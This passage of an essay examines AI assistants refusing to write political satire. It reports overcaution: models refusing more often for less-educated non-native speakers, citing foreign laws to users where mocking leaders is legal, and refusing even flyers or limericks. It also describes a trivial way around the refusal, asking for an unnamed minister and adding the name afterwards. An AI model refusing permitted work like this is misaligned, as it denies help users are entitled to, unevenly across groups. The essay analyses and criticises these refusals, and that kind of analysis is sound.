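People writing in a second language have a further disadvantage, because comic timing is one of the last things anyone learns. A nurse who moved to the country five years ago may understand its politics well but struggle to imitate a minister's pompous way of talking. Some evidence suggests that such users have also met more refusals. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short invented user biographies before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a less-educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61 per cent when there was no biography.

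That is an old model, and the questions were about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4 hardly refused anyone in the same test, so the problem wasn't universal even then. Still, if the model has to judge who is joking, it has another chance to misjudge people who write awkward English. A consistent blanket refusal would avoid that unfairness, but it would also deny help to the nurse, who needed it most.

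Writing in one's first language may not solve the problem. Tang describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. A model that gives a more guarded answer to a plain question in Chinese might well write a tamer joke in Chinese too, though the researchers didn't ask for satire.

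Critics of powerful leaders got the least help in the Oversight Board's test. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where mocking the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia is legal, but the models sometimes cited Thai or Saudi law. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who would get less help with a protest about events in China than with one about events in Chile.

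Some of that caution is well meant. A writer in Bangkok could go to prison for a limerick about the king, so an assistant helps by mentioning the risk. But that writer may know far more about the risk than the assistant can tell them, and a writer in Brisbane doesn't face it. A warning would serve both writers better than a refusal.

### Going to another model

Defenders of refusal sometimes reply that nobody loses anything, because a user whom Claude turns down can ask Grok. Permissive alternatives do exist. Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1 per cent on SpeechMap's test, the highest result at the time, just ahead of Grok 4. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Mistral also offers much smaller models that people can run on their own computers.

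If everyone who is refused goes to another model, the public loses no satire, but refusal prevents no forgeries either. Refusal does more good than harm only if it deters forgers more than satirists, and the opposite seems more likely. A user who wants a silly speech for a brother's birthday may give up after one refusal, while someone planning to post fifty fake quotes before an election has a reason to spend an evening installing an open model.

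Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 satirists and ten forgers, and that 40 per cent of the satirists and 90 per cent of the forgers try elsewhere. The refusals then prevent 600 jokes and one forgery. These numbers are invented, and the real case for refusal could be stronger, particularly if the one forgery was serious. Dean.Bot is limited evidence of whether refused users go elsewhere. Its makers had reportedly replaced ChatGPT with open-source technology before OpenAI suspended their account, but they took the bot down after the suspension. They also had a budget and a political client, so they are a poor guide to what an individual user would do.

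Switching assistants can be hard for honest users too. Some have access only to the assistant that their school or employer pays for. Others use a writing app without knowing which company's model it runs on, and the Oversight Board points out that a refusal trained into such a model can carry over into every product built on it. Gupta and colleagues also found that small open models tend to be worse at understanding satire.

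A flat refusal can make an invented quote more dangerous if the user then goes to a more permissive model. That model may write the believable version of the pensions line with no label. An assistant that sets conditions instead of refusing would have turned the line into the one about stairlifts and suggested a label.

### A stand-in instead of a refusal

An assistant that won't write a speech for the real Candidate A can still offer one for a fictional stand-in such as Sir Digby Thrift. Research on how people react to refusals suggests that users would prefer this to a flat refusal, though nobody has tested it with satire.

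Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful. In one, the participant supposedly wanted classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to offend people. The answers ranged from "I can't answer that" to full help. Partial compliance, a general answer that leaves out the usable details, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine models in the study rarely answered this way.

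That figure doesn't apply directly to Sir Digby, because partial compliance in this study was deliberately vague and didn't admit to leaving anything out. A vague mock speech is useless, but a speech for Sir Digby is a complete piece of comedy with one name changed. It is also more honest, provided the assistant explains why it changed the name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises research finding that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation and an alternative.

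Zheng and colleagues also found that people liked full help best, even when the researchers had given them a malicious reason for asking. User satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to refuse, because someone who wants to deceive people with a fake quote will be satisfied with a convincing one, though it is more useful for deciding how to refuse.

How much a satirist loses by using a stand-in depends on the joke. A speech about moving the coast works nearly as well if Sir Digby gives it, and a writer in Bangkok may prefer a king with an invented name. But a joke about something Candidate A did last Tuesday doesn't work without Candidate A.

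### Other ways to write the joke

The best defense of refusal is that satire doesn't depend on invented quotes. A user can ask for a mocking essay about Candidate A's committees, a limerick, or a sketch in which other people complain about Candidate A. Readers can't mistake any of these for the candidate's own words. Users can also write the quotes themselves, and in many countries the law protects the result if it is plainly a parody. A rule against invented quotes is quite narrow compared with a ban on satire.

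This is a good reply if the rule is that narrow. Anthropic's instruction to Claude is wider and would rule out the limerick and the sketch as well as the quotes. Several of the models the Oversight Board tested were reluctant to write even a flyer. A company that wants to rely on this reply has to make sure its assistant will write the alternatives for every leader.

Users can also get around the rule easily. A satirist can ask for a speech by an unnamed minister who wants to move the coast inland, then type in Candidate A's name. This takes about five seconds, so refusing seems to inconvenience satirists very little. It also seems to do little to stop forgers, who can ask for a believable remark about pensions from "a politician" and add the name afterwards.

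The trick works badly for parody that depends on a particular voice. If Candidate A answers every question with a story about a grandfather's allotment, the joke is that the allotment turns up in a speech about coastal engineering. The user would have to explain this habit to the assistant, along with the candidate's favourite phrases and the way the stories never reach a point. A user who can describe all that could almost write the speech alone. Without that description, the assistant will produce a speech that could be about any politician.
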